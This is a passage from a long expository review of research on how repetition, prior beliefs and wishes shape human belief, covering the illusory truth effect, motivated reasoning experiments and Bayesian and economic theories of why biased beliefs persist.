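### The illusory truth effect

People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, which Lynn Hasher and colleagues first reported in 1977. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes how Hasher's team asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", and then to judge a mix of old and new statements two and four weeks later. People rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

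Most later experiments take a single session. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025), Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues had 527 people read 60 claims about invented brands, do arithmetic for about a minute, and then rate the truth of 120 claims, half of them new. A computer chose the first 60 claims at random for each person, so the repeated claims were no more plausible than the new ones, but people still rated them as truer.

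The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence takes less effort to read, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The best evidence for this is that the effect can reverse when people learn to associate ease with falsehood. Another explanation, compatible with the first, is that reading a sentence strengthens the links in memory between the things it mentions, so the sentence seems more coherent the next time.

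*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The simple average was g = 0.57, but smaller studies tended to report larger effects, probably in part because small studies that find no effect often go unpublished. Ye and colleagues corrected for this by estimating what a perfectly precise study would find, which lowered the effect to 0.37. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that the average person gives repeated statements a higher truth rating than about 64% of people give new ones. The correction is less reliable when results vary as much as these do. Many of the original papers also left out figures needed for the calculation, and other assumptions about those figures give estimates between 0.35 and 0.44.

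Cognitive ability makes little difference to the illusory truth effect. Paying people to be accurate doesn't remove it, although payment does narrow partisan gaps in surveys. This makes sense if repetition changes what people believe, because party loyalty gives them no reason to misreport their beliefs about trivia such as facts about koalas. Even people who know better can be susceptible, but psychologists disagree about why. One view is that people judge a statement by how easy it is to process before they consult what they know. Experiments in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) instead support the view that people consult their knowledge first and rely on ease when their knowledge is insufficient.

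The effect depends a good deal on what people do when they first see a statement. It averages 0.47 if they only read the statement, and 0.10, which is not distinguishable from zero, if they have to judge whether it is true. In a second experiment by Bell and colleagues, people who judged each claim when they first saw it likewise went on to rate old and new claims as equally true. Judging a claim may bring relevant knowledge to mind, and reminds people that some of the claims could be false.

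However, judging whether claims are true when one first meets them looks like a weak remedy in everyday life. Ye and colleagues report that the protection fades after about two days, which may be why Hasher's participants showed the effect two weeks later even though they had judged every statement the first time. People would also have to remember to judge claims, and a general warning that some claims are false did not reliably reduce the effect.

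### Feeling that one always knew

Repetition can also change what people think they knew in the first place. Felix Speckmann and Christian Unkelbach ran four experiments with 773 people, which The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* reports. In the first, people read 25 trivia statements, such as "A koala's pouch opens rearward". They then saw these again along with 25 new ones, and said which they had already known. They claimed to have known more of the repeated statements. The same happened in an experiment with false statements, such as "Golf was originally called mintonette". (That was volleyball.)

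In the last two experiments, people who claimed to know a statement also had to say where they had learned it, for instance from a book or from television. Even when asked this, they rarely realized that they had only just read it. Some attributed claims they had read in an untrustworthy source to trustworthy ones.

A false belief is hard to notice because it looks like knowledge to the person who has it. Misremembering where the belief came from makes it even harder to notice, because people who ask themselves how they know may find a reassuring answer.

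### When repetition is good evidence

Outside the laboratory, repetition is often evidence about whether a claim is true, although calling the effect an illusion assumes that it is not. Suppose you are three times as likely to have heard a true claim before as a false one. By Bayes' rule, recognizing a claim that you would otherwise give a 50% chance of being true should raise that probability to 75%. If false claims were instead three times as likely to be familiar, recognizing the claim should lower the probability to 25%.

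A reviewer of Ye and colleagues' paper similarly says in the published *Peer Review File* that ease of processing is a valid sign of truth, because claims that are coherent and fit what we know are easier to process. But people, the reviewer adds, don't notice when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as a readable font.

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* develops this view into a formal model, in which trusting repeated statements more than new ones makes a person's beliefs more accurate as long as the source usually tells the truth. The model implies that the effect should shrink when most statements are false, and in a preregistered experiment with 4,947 people it shrank substantially. Most people who saw mainly false statements showed no effect, and some believed statements less when they were repeated.

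Other results fit this less well. Bell and colleagues labeled either 20% or 60% of their claims as advertising, and the share made no difference to the effect. Ye and colleagues found no link between the share of true statements in a study and the size of its effect. But advertisements aren't necessarily false, and Ye and colleagues compared studies that differed in many other ways. The large experiment is a more direct test and suggests that people can adjust to an unreliable source. Bell and colleagues' result suggests that people don't always adjust when the only hint is an ordinary advertising label.

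Even if the habit is sensible, it can mislead people. Hearing a claim from three people who each checked it is much better evidence than hearing it three times from one person, but a sentence may become easier to read either way. An advertiser can exploit this by buying more advertisements, though people may start to distrust a message they hear too often.

### How people judge the news

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found to be false. People told the two apart well (a difference of d = 1.12), which they would not have done if they simply believed whatever they read.

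They also made slightly larger errors about true news than about false news. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), they rated true news 0.60 and false news 0.36 on average, so they were off by 0.40 and 0.36. After Pfänder and Altay weighted the studies, this bias towards doubt came to d = 0.32. Truth-default theory might lead one to expect the opposite bias, but the theory is mainly about people talking to each other, and many people distrust journalists. The illusory truth effect is also smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia (0.41).

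People's politics affected how much of the news they believed, but not how well they told true news from false. They were much more skeptical of news that favored the other side, and showed no clear bias towards doubt or belief when news favored their own. This fits the payment experiments in the previous section, where money mainly made people accept true headlines that favored the other party. Pfänder and Altay conclude that getting people to accept true news offers more to gain than getting them to reject false news.

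These results may overstate how well people tell true headlines from false ones. Researchers choose the headlines, and some false stories are easy to spot. Participants also know they are supposed to judge accuracy, which people scrolling through their phones may not be thinking about.

### From trivia to beliefs people care about

Of the 366 effect sizes that Ye and colleagues collected, 309 came from plain statements, mostly trivia, and only 12 from opinions or marketing claims. Nearly all of the studies took place in Europe or North America. Ye and colleagues also left out experiments in which people encountered a statement more than once before the test, so their estimate of 0.37 describes the effect of a single repetition. Multiplying it would not give the effect of hearing a campaign slogan hundreds of times, as a voter may.

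The use of trivia is the biggest limit on what these experiments can show. Someone who believes a rumor about a politician she dislikes may have heard it often, may find it likely given what else she believes, or may want it to be true. The trivia experiments show that hearing a statement before can be enough to make it more believable. They can't measure how much wanting it to be true adds, because hardly anyone has a stake in trivia such as which way a koala's pouch opens.

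## Experiments that separate wishes from prior beliefs

One way to find out what a wish adds to a belief is to show the same evidence to people who hope for different answers. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), two fictitious studies of whether the death penalty deters murder were given to 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. One study found that it deters murder and the other found the opposite. The studies also differed in method: one compared neighboring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that neither side's study always had the better method.

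The students rated how well each study was done, on a scale from -8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and -1.6 to the one that didn't. Opponents gave them -2.1 and -0.3. After reading both studies, supporters said they favored the death penalty more, and opponents said they favored it less. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence can drive opposing sides further apart.

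That conclusion has not held up well. The students had estimated their own changes of opinion, and later researchers who measured opinions before and after found no such polarization. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, also changed the design by randomly assigning nearly 700 people to read two studies that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, or a mixture. On a seven-point scale, belief that the death penalty reduces crime ended up about a point higher among people who read two favorable studies than among those who read two unfavorable ones. This was true of both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

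People who read one study on each side did show much the same bias in their ratings as the students had in 1979. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments in which more than 18,000 people judged information that either suited or challenged their politics but was otherwise the same. In some experiments the information was a scientific study with a liberal or a conservative result, and in others it was a policy backed by one party or the other. On average, the correlation between how well the information suited people's politics and how favorably they judged it was 0.245, which corresponds to a d of about 0.5 for two groups of equal size.

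The correlation was practically the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). But when Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a website how biased the average Democrat and the average Republican were, supporters of each party thought the other side was much more biased.

### Doubting a study without wishing it false

Prior beliefs alone could explain what looks like motivated reasoning in these results, so the objection that critics raised in the 1970s applies here too. Suppose a woman doesn't care whether the death penalty deters murder, but what she has read so far makes her 90% sure that it doesn't. She assumes that half of all studies are sound. To keep the numbers simple, suppose she also assumes that a sound study always gets the right answer and an unsound one is right half the time.

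She thinks a sound study has a 10% chance of finding deterrence and an unsound study has a 50% chance. So if a study does find deterrence, the probability that it is sound is 10/(10 + 50), or 17%. If the same study had found no deterrence, the probability would have been 90/(90 + 50), or 64%. She rates the study very differently depending on its result, even though she is following the rules of probability and has nothing to gain from either answer.

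*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) discusses this objection. When experimenters reverse a study's result, they change both whether readers like the result and whether it fits what readers already believe. Experiments with party endorsements have a similar problem. A Democrat who trusts her party to look closely at welfare bills has some reason to think better of a bill it supports, whatever she wants to be true.

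Ditto and colleagues accept that such explanations are "notoriously difficult to rule out completely", but argue that they become less plausible when people rate a study's quality rather than its conclusion. This argument doesn't help much, since the woman in the example was rating quality.

The students in 1979 may still have been biased. Years of wishful thinking may have made a supporter of the death penalty 90% sure that it works. But the experiment can't distinguish her from someone who is 90% sure for good reasons.

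### Are abler people more biased?

The same problem affects a more surprising claim, that people who reason well are more politically biased than people who reason badly. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans disagree about climate change, fracking and several other factual questions, and the gap tends to be widest among those with the most education, scientific knowledge or skill with numbers. One explanation is that clever people are better at finding reasons to believe what suits them.

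Dan Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment on what they called motivated numeracy. They showed people a table of invented results that was easy to misread. For example, such a table might show that 200 of the 300 patients who used a new skin cream got better, as did 100 of the 120 who didn't use it. More people recovered with the cream, but their recovery rate was lower (67% rather than 83%), so the cream probably made things worse. Other people saw a similar table about crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns.

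People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate partisans disagreed the most. Kahan argued that they checked the arithmetic only when they disliked the obvious answer. But a numerate person with no political motive might also check the arithmetic when an answer surprised her.

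The result has not replicated reliably. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in a preregistered 2021 study and did not confirm that numerate people were more biased. In Sweden, Lind and colleagues used a version about refugees and crime. They found that people's views affected how they read the table, but did not find that this effect was stronger in more numerate people.

*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), by the same team that raised the objection about prior beliefs, used a design that takes them into account. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans gave the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each answer they saw "TRUE" or "FALSE", a hint they knew was right two times out of three. Later they gave their probabilities again. Since the hint was twice as likely to be right as wrong, "TRUE" should have moved someone from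 50% to 67%, or from 80% to 89%. Any difference between the correct figure and a person's second answer was an error, and the researchers could check whether it favored the person's party.

Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems that reward analytic thinking. Those who scored well came closer to the correct probabilities, and there was little evidence that their errors were more partisan than other people's.

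Another advantage of the design is that it measures what people believe after seeing evidence rather than what they think of the evidence. These can differ greatly. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking by women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical of the research than other people were, but they still came to think themselves considerably more likely to get the disease. On the other hand, a hint that says only "TRUE" or "FALSE" contains very little to argue with, so someone who is good at finding flaws in a long article might not get the chance to use that skill.

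Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, used more complicated material, asking people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom to judge difficult news items about immigration, climate change, inequality and science (including public health and conspiracy theories). They measured bias by comparing how often people were right when the correct answer suited their views with how often they were right when it didn't. People with more education or higher scores on an intelligence test were right more often in both cases, but averaged over the four topics, ability made no clear difference to the size of the bias.

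Science was the exception. More education did not make people better at judging the science items, and it made their answers more biased. Participants then saw a partly reliable report on each item and could change their answers. On science, people with higher intelligence scores were more likely to keep an answer that suited them when the report contradicted it.

Cefala and colleagues attribute the effect of education to more educated people having stronger opinions about science in the first place. So educated people may be no more biased in their reasoning than others who feel as strongly. The study also doesn't separate wishes from prior beliefs. Someone who opposes immigration may accept a bad story about immigrants because she wants it to be true, or because it fits other things she has read.

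I think there is now little support for the general claim that ability makes people more biased. Ability usually makes people more accurate, including about facts they would rather not accept. It may make bias worse on a few subjects where able people have strong opinions.

### Messages that contain no information

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided the problem of prior beliefs by writing messages from which people should learn nothing, so he did not have to measure how much they should learn.

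For one question in his experiment, Thaler told participants that the American murder rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked what it was in 2016. He assumed that Republicans would like the answer to be high and Democrats would like it to be low. Each participant gave a median guess, a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A computer then randomly chose either True News, a source that sent only true messages, or Fake News, which sent only false ones. Without knowing which source it was, the participant read a message that the answer was greater or less than their guess, and estimated the probability that it came from True News.

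Suppose a woman guesses 60 and reads that the answer is greater than 60. If the message is from True News, the answer must be above 60, and if it is from Fake News, the answer must be below 60. She has just said that these are equally likely. So she learns nothing about the source from the message, and if she started out thinking there was a 50% chance it was True News, she should still think so. The same is true if she reads that the answer is less than 60. It makes no difference whether she is a Republican or a Democrat, or how she arrived at 60, because Thaler built the message around her own guess.

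Thaler describes a person who departs from this with Bayes' rule and one extra term:

logit P(T | x) = logit p + log [P(x | T) / P(x | F)] + φ [m(T, x) − m(F, x)]

Here T means that the source is True News, F that it is Fake News, and x is the message. The logit of a probability p is its log odds, log [p / (1 − p)], which is zero at 50%. The left side is what the person believes after reading the message. The first term on the right is what she believed before, and the second is the log of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the message should change her belief. In the last term, which represents the wish, the function m measures how much she would like the message to be true or false, and φ measures how much that affects her belief. If φ is zero, the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating.

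Both sources are equally likely to send either message, so the likelihood ratio is 1, its log is zero, and the second term disappears. If people still trust a message more when it suits their party, the last term is the obvious explanation, because being too slow to change one's mind, or too attached to what one already believes, would affect both messages equally.

Thaler ran an online experiment with about 1,000 Americans in 2018. Those who preferred one party to the other answered questions on nine political topics. They rated messages that suited their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6 points). The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics, and it was larger for stronger partisans. Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States. People trusted messages about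 these more than messages that didn't suit their party, but less than messages that did. A second experiment a year later confirmed the results.

If the gap is split evenly around 50%, people gave welcome messages about a 54.5% chance of being true and unwelcome ones about 45.5%. The log odds of 54.5% are about 0.18, so the wish term is worth about 0.18 in one direction for welcome messages and in the other for unwelcome ones. In terms of the likelihood ratios described earlier, people treated a welcome message as if it were 1.2 times as likely to come from True News as from Fake News. (They were in fact somewhat trusting overall, with an average rating of 57.4%, but this hardly changes the calculation.)

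People also trusted Fake News more than True News on the political questions, by about six percentage points, but not on the neutral ones. The design would produce this result if past wishes had already affected people's guesses. For example, someone who wants the murder rate to be high has probably guessed too high. True News will then tell him that the answer is lower, which he doesn't want to hear, and Fake News will tell him that it is higher.

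Half of the participants could revise their guesses after reading the message. They were more likely to follow messages that suited their party, and they tended to move further from the average guess. So their opinions moved apart even though none of them had learned anything. In the original death penalty experiment, by contrast, participants had read evidence about the death penalty.

### Other explanations for the gap

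Thaler's design depends on people reporting their medians correctly, and many people probably don't know what a median is. But random mistakes would not produce a gap that favors their own party. Reporting an average instead of a median would not produce one either, unless people thought large errors were more likely in one direction than the other. Thaler found much the same gap when people's guesses lay exactly halfway between the upper and lower limits they had given, which suggests that these people did not expect lopsided errors.

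People might also have answered to support their party rather than to say what they believed, as some do in surveys. They had some reason not to, since more accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $10. Thaler adds that anyone who wanted to support their party could have done so in the first guess, and would then have had no reason to move that guess further in the same direction after the message.

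A possibility that is harder to dismiss is that people may have guessed quickly at first, then thought more when they saw the message. If further thought tended to bring to mind facts that favor their party, their real median would have moved by the time they rated the message. Thaler notes that people spent almost the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), but they could have spent that time thinking of different things. Still, it would be odd for further thought to favor each person's own party unless wishes affected what came to mind, which is close to what Kunda meant by motivated reasoning.

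### Assigning the wish at random

Thaler inferred what people wanted from the party they preferred. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a test can separate wishes from prior beliefs only if experimenters manipulate the wishes, and that nobody had yet done this cleanly in politics. This is easier outside politics, where experimenters can randomly assign what each person will want.

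International debating competitions routinely assign debaters at random to argue for or against a motion, so the two groups should have the same beliefs on average beforehand. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele surveyed debaters at several of these competitions. After learning their side, debaters became more likely to believe factual claims that supported it, and more confident that it was the stronger side. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had heard both sides argue for an hour, and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

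This shows that having to defend a position can change what people believe about the facts, but it's less clear that they change their minds because they want the position to be true. A debater preparing a case for one side spends that time thinking of reasons for it, and those reasons might sway even someone who doesn't care about the answer.

*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) used no arguments and instead made people want a particular outcome by paying them for it. In each round, 193 students at Purdue University saw two carts, each with an urn X and an urn Y that held different mixtures of purple and orange balls. A computer chose a cart and an urn, drew a ball and showed its color, and the students estimated the probability that it came from an urn X. In half of the rounds, they earned about 13 cents more if the computer had chosen urn X. In the other half, the choice of urn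 didn't affect their pay. They also earned more for accurate estimates in every round.

The carts represent two competing explanations of the same evidence. In one problem, 14 of the 20 balls in the first cart's urn X were purple, compared with 5 of the 20 in its urn Y. In the second cart, the numbers were 7 and 17. Suppose the ball is purple and X and Y were equally likely. The probability of urn X is then 14/19, or 74%, if the ball came from the first cart, and 7/24, or 29%, if it came from the second. The second cart is slightly more likely to be the source because it has more purple balls overall. Taking both carts into account, the correct probability of urn X is 49%.

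Many students gave answers close to the correct one. Others seemed to decide which cart fitted the ball best and then ignore the other, which in this problem means answering 29%. A slight preference can change their answer a lot. If the hope of an extra 13 cents makes the first cart seem the better fit, the answer jumps from 29% to 74%. The same hope can affect someone who considers both carts, but her answer will shift gradually.

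Overall, the extra payment raised the students' estimates for urn X by 1.7 percentage points. Qiao classified the students using the rounds without a preferred urn. Among the 132 who averaged over the two carts, the payment made a difference of 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Among the 33 who relied on the best-fitting cart, it made a difference of 8.4 points.

The second group is small, and its size depends on the statistical assumptions. If Qiao lets the two groups differ in how noisy their answers are, the second group has 63 students and the effect on them falls to 4.9 points, which is still clearly larger than the effect on the others. Qiao also expected the payment to matter most when the two carts fitted the ball almost equally well, because switching between them should then be easiest. The results were in that direction but were not statistically significant.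 The students reported only probabilities, so nobody knows how often they switched carts.

If the finding holds, the common debiasing advice to consider alternative explanations may not be enough. The students had both explanations in front of them the whole time, and some still settled on one. They may have needed practice in giving weight to an explanation they thought was probably wrong.

### Good and bad news about oneself

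Most people would like to be clever, so economists have often studied how people react to news about their own ability. In a typical experiment, people take a test and estimate the probability that they scored in the top half. They then get a hint that is right, say, two times out of three. Because the experimenters know the starting estimate and the reliability of the hint, they can calculate what the new estimate should be and see whether people revise their estimates more after good news than after bad.

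The results conflict. Thaler lists three experiments of this general kind in which people responded more to good news and five that found no such difference. According to Qiao, other experiments have found stronger responses to bad news. Some of the experiments on Thaler's list concerned outcomes that people wanted only because they would be paid for them, rather than people's ability.

People change their minds too little after any kind of news, which is part of why the effect of a wish is hard to detect. Suppose the right change is 17 percentage points, but people move by 8 after good news and 6 after bad. The effect of the wish is the two-point difference, which is much smaller than the shortfalls of 9 and 11 points, and a small experiment can easily miss it. Thaler's uninformative messages avoid this problem because the right change is zero.

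Wishful thinking also seems to depend on the setting. Qiao describes an experiment by Drobner in which people were too optimistic when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, and neutral when they did, perhaps because people hold back when they could soon be proved wrong. The effect of ambiguous evidence is less clear. Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking in an experiment when the evidence was more ambiguous. But in an experiment by Hu and Papadokonstantaki, people favored good news about themselves most when they knew exactly how reliable it was, and not at all when its reliability was ambiguous.

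One of Thaler's questions was about how well participants had done in his experiment compared with others. Participants trusted flattering messages more than unflattering ones. A later analysis found this only among men, while women on average treated the two kinds of message alike.

The evidence that wishes affect memory is more consistent. Florian Zimmermann gave people feedback on an intelligence test and asked about their performance either soon afterwards or a month later. At first, good and bad feedback both changed what people believed. A month later, the good feedback still had an effect, but the effect of the bad feedback had largely faded, and people were worse at recalling it. Offering them more money for accuracy reduced the bias. An hour-long experiment might therefore show people adjusting their beliefs quite well to bad news, but miss the later forgetting.

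### How large the effect is

When researchers isolate a wish from everything else, its effect on a single judgment is usually small. Thaler's nine-point gap is between trust in welcome messages and trust in unwelcome ones. Compared with neutral messages, people trusted welcome ones about four points more and unwelcome ones about five points less. Qiao's 1.7 points also measures the effect of having a wish against having none, though with only 13 cents at stake, the wish was probably weak. The larger figures from experiments like the one on the death penalty include the effects of prior beliefs, and nobody knows how large the figures would be without those effects.

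Small effects could still add up. If a person exaggerated every piece of evidence by a factor of 1.2 in favor of what she hoped, ten pieces of worthless evidence would take her from 50% to 86% confidence that her hope was true. Someone with the opposite hope would end up at 14% on the same claim. This is only arithmetic, since the experiments don't show whether the bias stays as strong from one message to the next. But one good piece of evidence, three times as likely if her hope is false as if it is true, would cancel about six of those ten exaggerations if she weighed it properly.

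## Theories of why biased beliefs persist

Wanting something to be true usually has only a small effect on any one judgment, so it isn't obvious why people keep false beliefs for decades. Theorists have proposed several explanations, each of which implies a different remedy.

### Distrust without a motive

Biased beliefs may persist for reasons unrelated to what people wish were true. Suppose Ann is 90% sure of a claim, Ben gives it a 10% chance, and neither cares whether it is true. A source then denies it. Both think there is a 50% chance that the source is right 90% of the time and a 50% chance that it is right only half the time. Averaged over these two possibilities, the source would deny a true claim 30% of the time and a false one 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the denial should lower Ann's confidence in the claim to about 79% and Ben's to about 4.5%.

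They also judge the source by what it said, as the woman in the previous section's example judged a study by its result. Ann now gives the source a 26% chance of being reliable, while Ben gives it 62%. If the source then denies an unrelated claim that both consider 50% likely, Ann will lower her estimate of that claim to 39% and Ben will lower his to 25%. They will then disagree about a claim they had agreed on, without either having made a mistake.

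Ann and Ben moved in the same direction. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, work out when two people should instead move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. The two must disagree about another fact that affects what the evidence means. For example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. If one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, they will draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player. Similarly, if Ann suspected that the source was usually wrong, its denial would make her more confident.

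The same idea can explain how mixed evidence might have divided the students in the 1979 death penalty experiment. Suppose a supporter thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, and an 80% chance that most experts believe it doesn't. An opponent thinks there is a 20% chance that it deters murder, and an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. Both assume that studies are right 90% of the time if the experts are right, but only 50% of the time if the experts are wrong, because of the experts' bias.

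On these assumptions, one study that finds no deterrence lowers the two people's belief in deterrence to about 67% and 7%. A second study that finds deterrence then raises it to 88% and 12%, further apart than they started. Two studies are more likely to conflict if their results are as random as coin tosses, so the conflict suggests that the experts are wrong. Each person thinks the experts are on the other side, so each becomes more confident in their own view.

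Jern and colleagues claim only that the students might have thought this way. To test whether people can reason like this, they gave 417 people a medical puzzle with two contradictory test results. In one version, the correct response was to dismiss the less likely result and become more certain of the original diagnosis. When the researchers first asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% of people became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain.

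The main objection is that real polarization is often predictable. Someone who moves to a town where nearly everyone votes for the other party can probably guess which way her opinions will drift. As Dorst explains in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, a Bayesian could not make this guess, because her current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. The supporter of the death penalty obeys this rule. Before reading two studies, she should see a 40% chance that they will conflict and leave her at 88%, a 30% chance that both will find deterrence and take her to 96%, and a 30% chance that neither will and take her down to 54%. The average of these is 80%, her current probability.

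Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that no choice of background beliefs or pattern of trust avoids this objection, though he thinks predictable polarization can be rational if one gives up some standard Bayesian assumptions. The objection is weaker against the simpler story about Ann and Ben, which explains why disagreement lasts rather than why it grows.

If distrust is the problem, the remedy is to establish that a source is reliable before using it to correct anyone. If Ann had known from the start that the source was right 90% of the time, its denial would have lowered her confidence from 90% to 50%, instead of to 79%.

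### Beliefs that people value

People may also keep a belief because it benefits them. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) treats beliefs rather like possessions. Some are comforting, such as the belief that one is healthy. Others are useful, since a person confident of success may work harder and convince others more easily. But false beliefs also lead to bad decisions, so people trade accuracy against these benefits, usually without realizing it.

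A simple model shows how the trade works. Let r be the probability that the evidence supports and b the probability that the person comes to believe. She gains v × b from the belief, so v measures how much she would like the claim to be true. She also pays a cost of c(b − r)², which rises steeply as she departs from the evidence. She does best when

b = r + v/(2c)

If r is 0.4 and v is 0.2, she will believe the claim with probability 0.5 when c is 1. With the same evidence and the same wish, she will believe it with probability 0.8 when c is 0.25, because mistakes then matter less.

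The best argument for this theory is that people sometimes avoid information. Someone who only wants to make good decisions has no reason to turn down free information, since she can always ignore it. Yet many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, refuse a test that is free, accurate and available anonymously. In an experiment by Eil and Rao, people could find out how they ranked against others in intelligence or looks. Those who expected good news would pay to hear it, and those who expected bad news would pay to avoid it. Distrust of the results can't explain why people would pay to avoid them, because someone who thought a result was worthless could just ignore it.

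People can also keep beliefs they value despite regular feedback. *Beliefs and Misbeliefs* (Bénabou, 2021) describes a study of 239 store managers who competed for large bonuses every quarter and learned how they ranked. They were still too optimistic about their next result. When the researchers asked about an earlier quarter, 68% remembered a better rank than they had achieved, and those who had done worse made larger errors. Managers who remembered better ranks also predicted better results, regardless of their actual rank.

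The theory's weakness is that nobody can observe v directly, so it is still hard to tell whether a belief comes from a strong wish or from good evidence. Bénabou and Tirole suggest some signs of a motivated belief, but these are not conclusive. One is that people get angry when someone challenges the belief, though they might also get angry because they think the challenger is dishonest. Another is that analytical people are often more prone to such beliefs, but the evidence for this comes partly from Kahan's experiments, which have not replicated reliably.

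This self-deception is also puzzling because the woman in the model must somehow register what the evidence supports in order to depart from it by the right amount. Bénabou and Tirole reply that people deceive themselves through attention and memory, mostly without being aware of it. Someone who knows that she tends to forget bad news will be a little suspicious of her own optimism, but she can't fully correct for news she no longer remembers.

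Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, goes further and treats belief as an unconscious decision, much like Pascal's wager. Suppose the evidence gives only a 20% chance that the climate is changing dramatically. If believing in the change is worth 10 when it is real and 2 when it isn't, the expected value of believing is 3.6. A person who expects a value of only 2 from believing that climate change is a hoax will believe in the change, against the evidence. The values might be very different for an oil executive.

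In the simple model, better evidence changes minds but leaves the bias in place. If new evidence lowers r from 0.4 to 0.2 while c stays at 0.25, belief falls from 0.8 to 0.6, which is still 0.4 too high. The bias shrinks only if people lose more by being wrong or value the belief less. The survey experiments that paid people for correct answers fit this prediction, although some participants may simply have stopped misreporting their beliefs.

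### Mistakes that cost the believer almost nothing

Individual voters bear little of the cost of their own political mistakes. Suppose a policy would cost each of a million voters $1,000, and a single vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether it passes. A voter who wrongly votes for the policy costs herself a tenth of a cent on average, and the whole electorate $1,000. If she enjoys believing in the policy, or her friends would think less of her for doubting it, she has little reason to check whether it works.

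The economist Bryan Caplan calls this rational irrationality. People are careful about beliefs that affect their own lives, but believe what they like when the consequences fall on others. Like pollution, this is a collective-action problem, because individually harmless contributions add up to harm. In the model, c is tiny for each voter even though the stakes for society are enormous.

Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition focuses on the benefit, v. It holds that people credit or dismiss evidence depending on whether it fits what most members of their group believe. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, argues that this serves the individual's interests, because some beliefs show loyalty to a group whose good opinion matters to her. For example, a farmer's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but he might lose friends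 if he changes his mind.

This theory explains why bias often seems worse in politics than in everyday life, but it predicts more bias than the surveys found. With r at 0.4 and v at 0.2, the formula predicts complete certainty once c falls to about 0.17, and c should be far lower for a voter. Voters should then believe whatever they like, but the surveys showed that Democrats and Republicans give fairly similar answers to most factual questions. Perhaps, as Kunda argued, people can't believe something without a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, however little a mistake would harm them.

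The calculation also assumes that voters are selfish. Someone who cares about a stranger's dollar just 1% as much as her own has about $10 at stake in that vote, which might be worth half an hour's reading. Some people also hold on to beliefs that seriously harm them. Bénabou mentions Covid patients who were still in denial when they were about to go on a ventilator. *Bad social norms rather than bad believers* suggests that people may just be following their community's norms about evidence, rather than protecting an identity out of loyalty.

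Groups can make bias worse even when nobody demands loyalty. In an experiment by Oprea and Yuksel, people took an intelligence test and estimated the chance that they were in the top half. Some could then see the estimate of a partner from the same half. The more pessimistic partner tended to raise their estimate towards the other's, but the more optimistic partner did not lower theirs. The effect was strongest in the bottom half, where raising an estimate made it less accurate. The effect disappeared when chance alone decided who was in which group.

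Bénabou's model suggests that harmful denial spreads more easily than harmless optimism. If a team's optimism keeps everyone working on a worthwhile project, bad news becomes less frightening and each member can face it. But if colleagues ignore warnings about a reckless investment, they make the likely losses worse, which gives each of them more reason to keep ignoring the warnings. This result is theoretical, but it would help explain how whole firms can ignore obvious risks.

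If rational irrationality is right, free courses in critical thinking will have trouble attracting voters, because an evening of their time is worth far more than a tenth of a cent. Moving decisions to settings where people bear the consequences of their own mistakes would make more sense. Kahan instead wants to reduce what people gain from holding biased beliefs. He argues in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017) that correct information is not enough, and that communicators must also stop factual questions from becoming badges of group membership. That is probably easier for a new vaccine than for climate change, where the two sides formed long ago.

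### Belief traps

A belief can also keep itself going. In *Belief traps*, Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues (2022) assume that evidence strengthens a belief and that the belief affects how strong the evidence looks, which creates a feedback loop.

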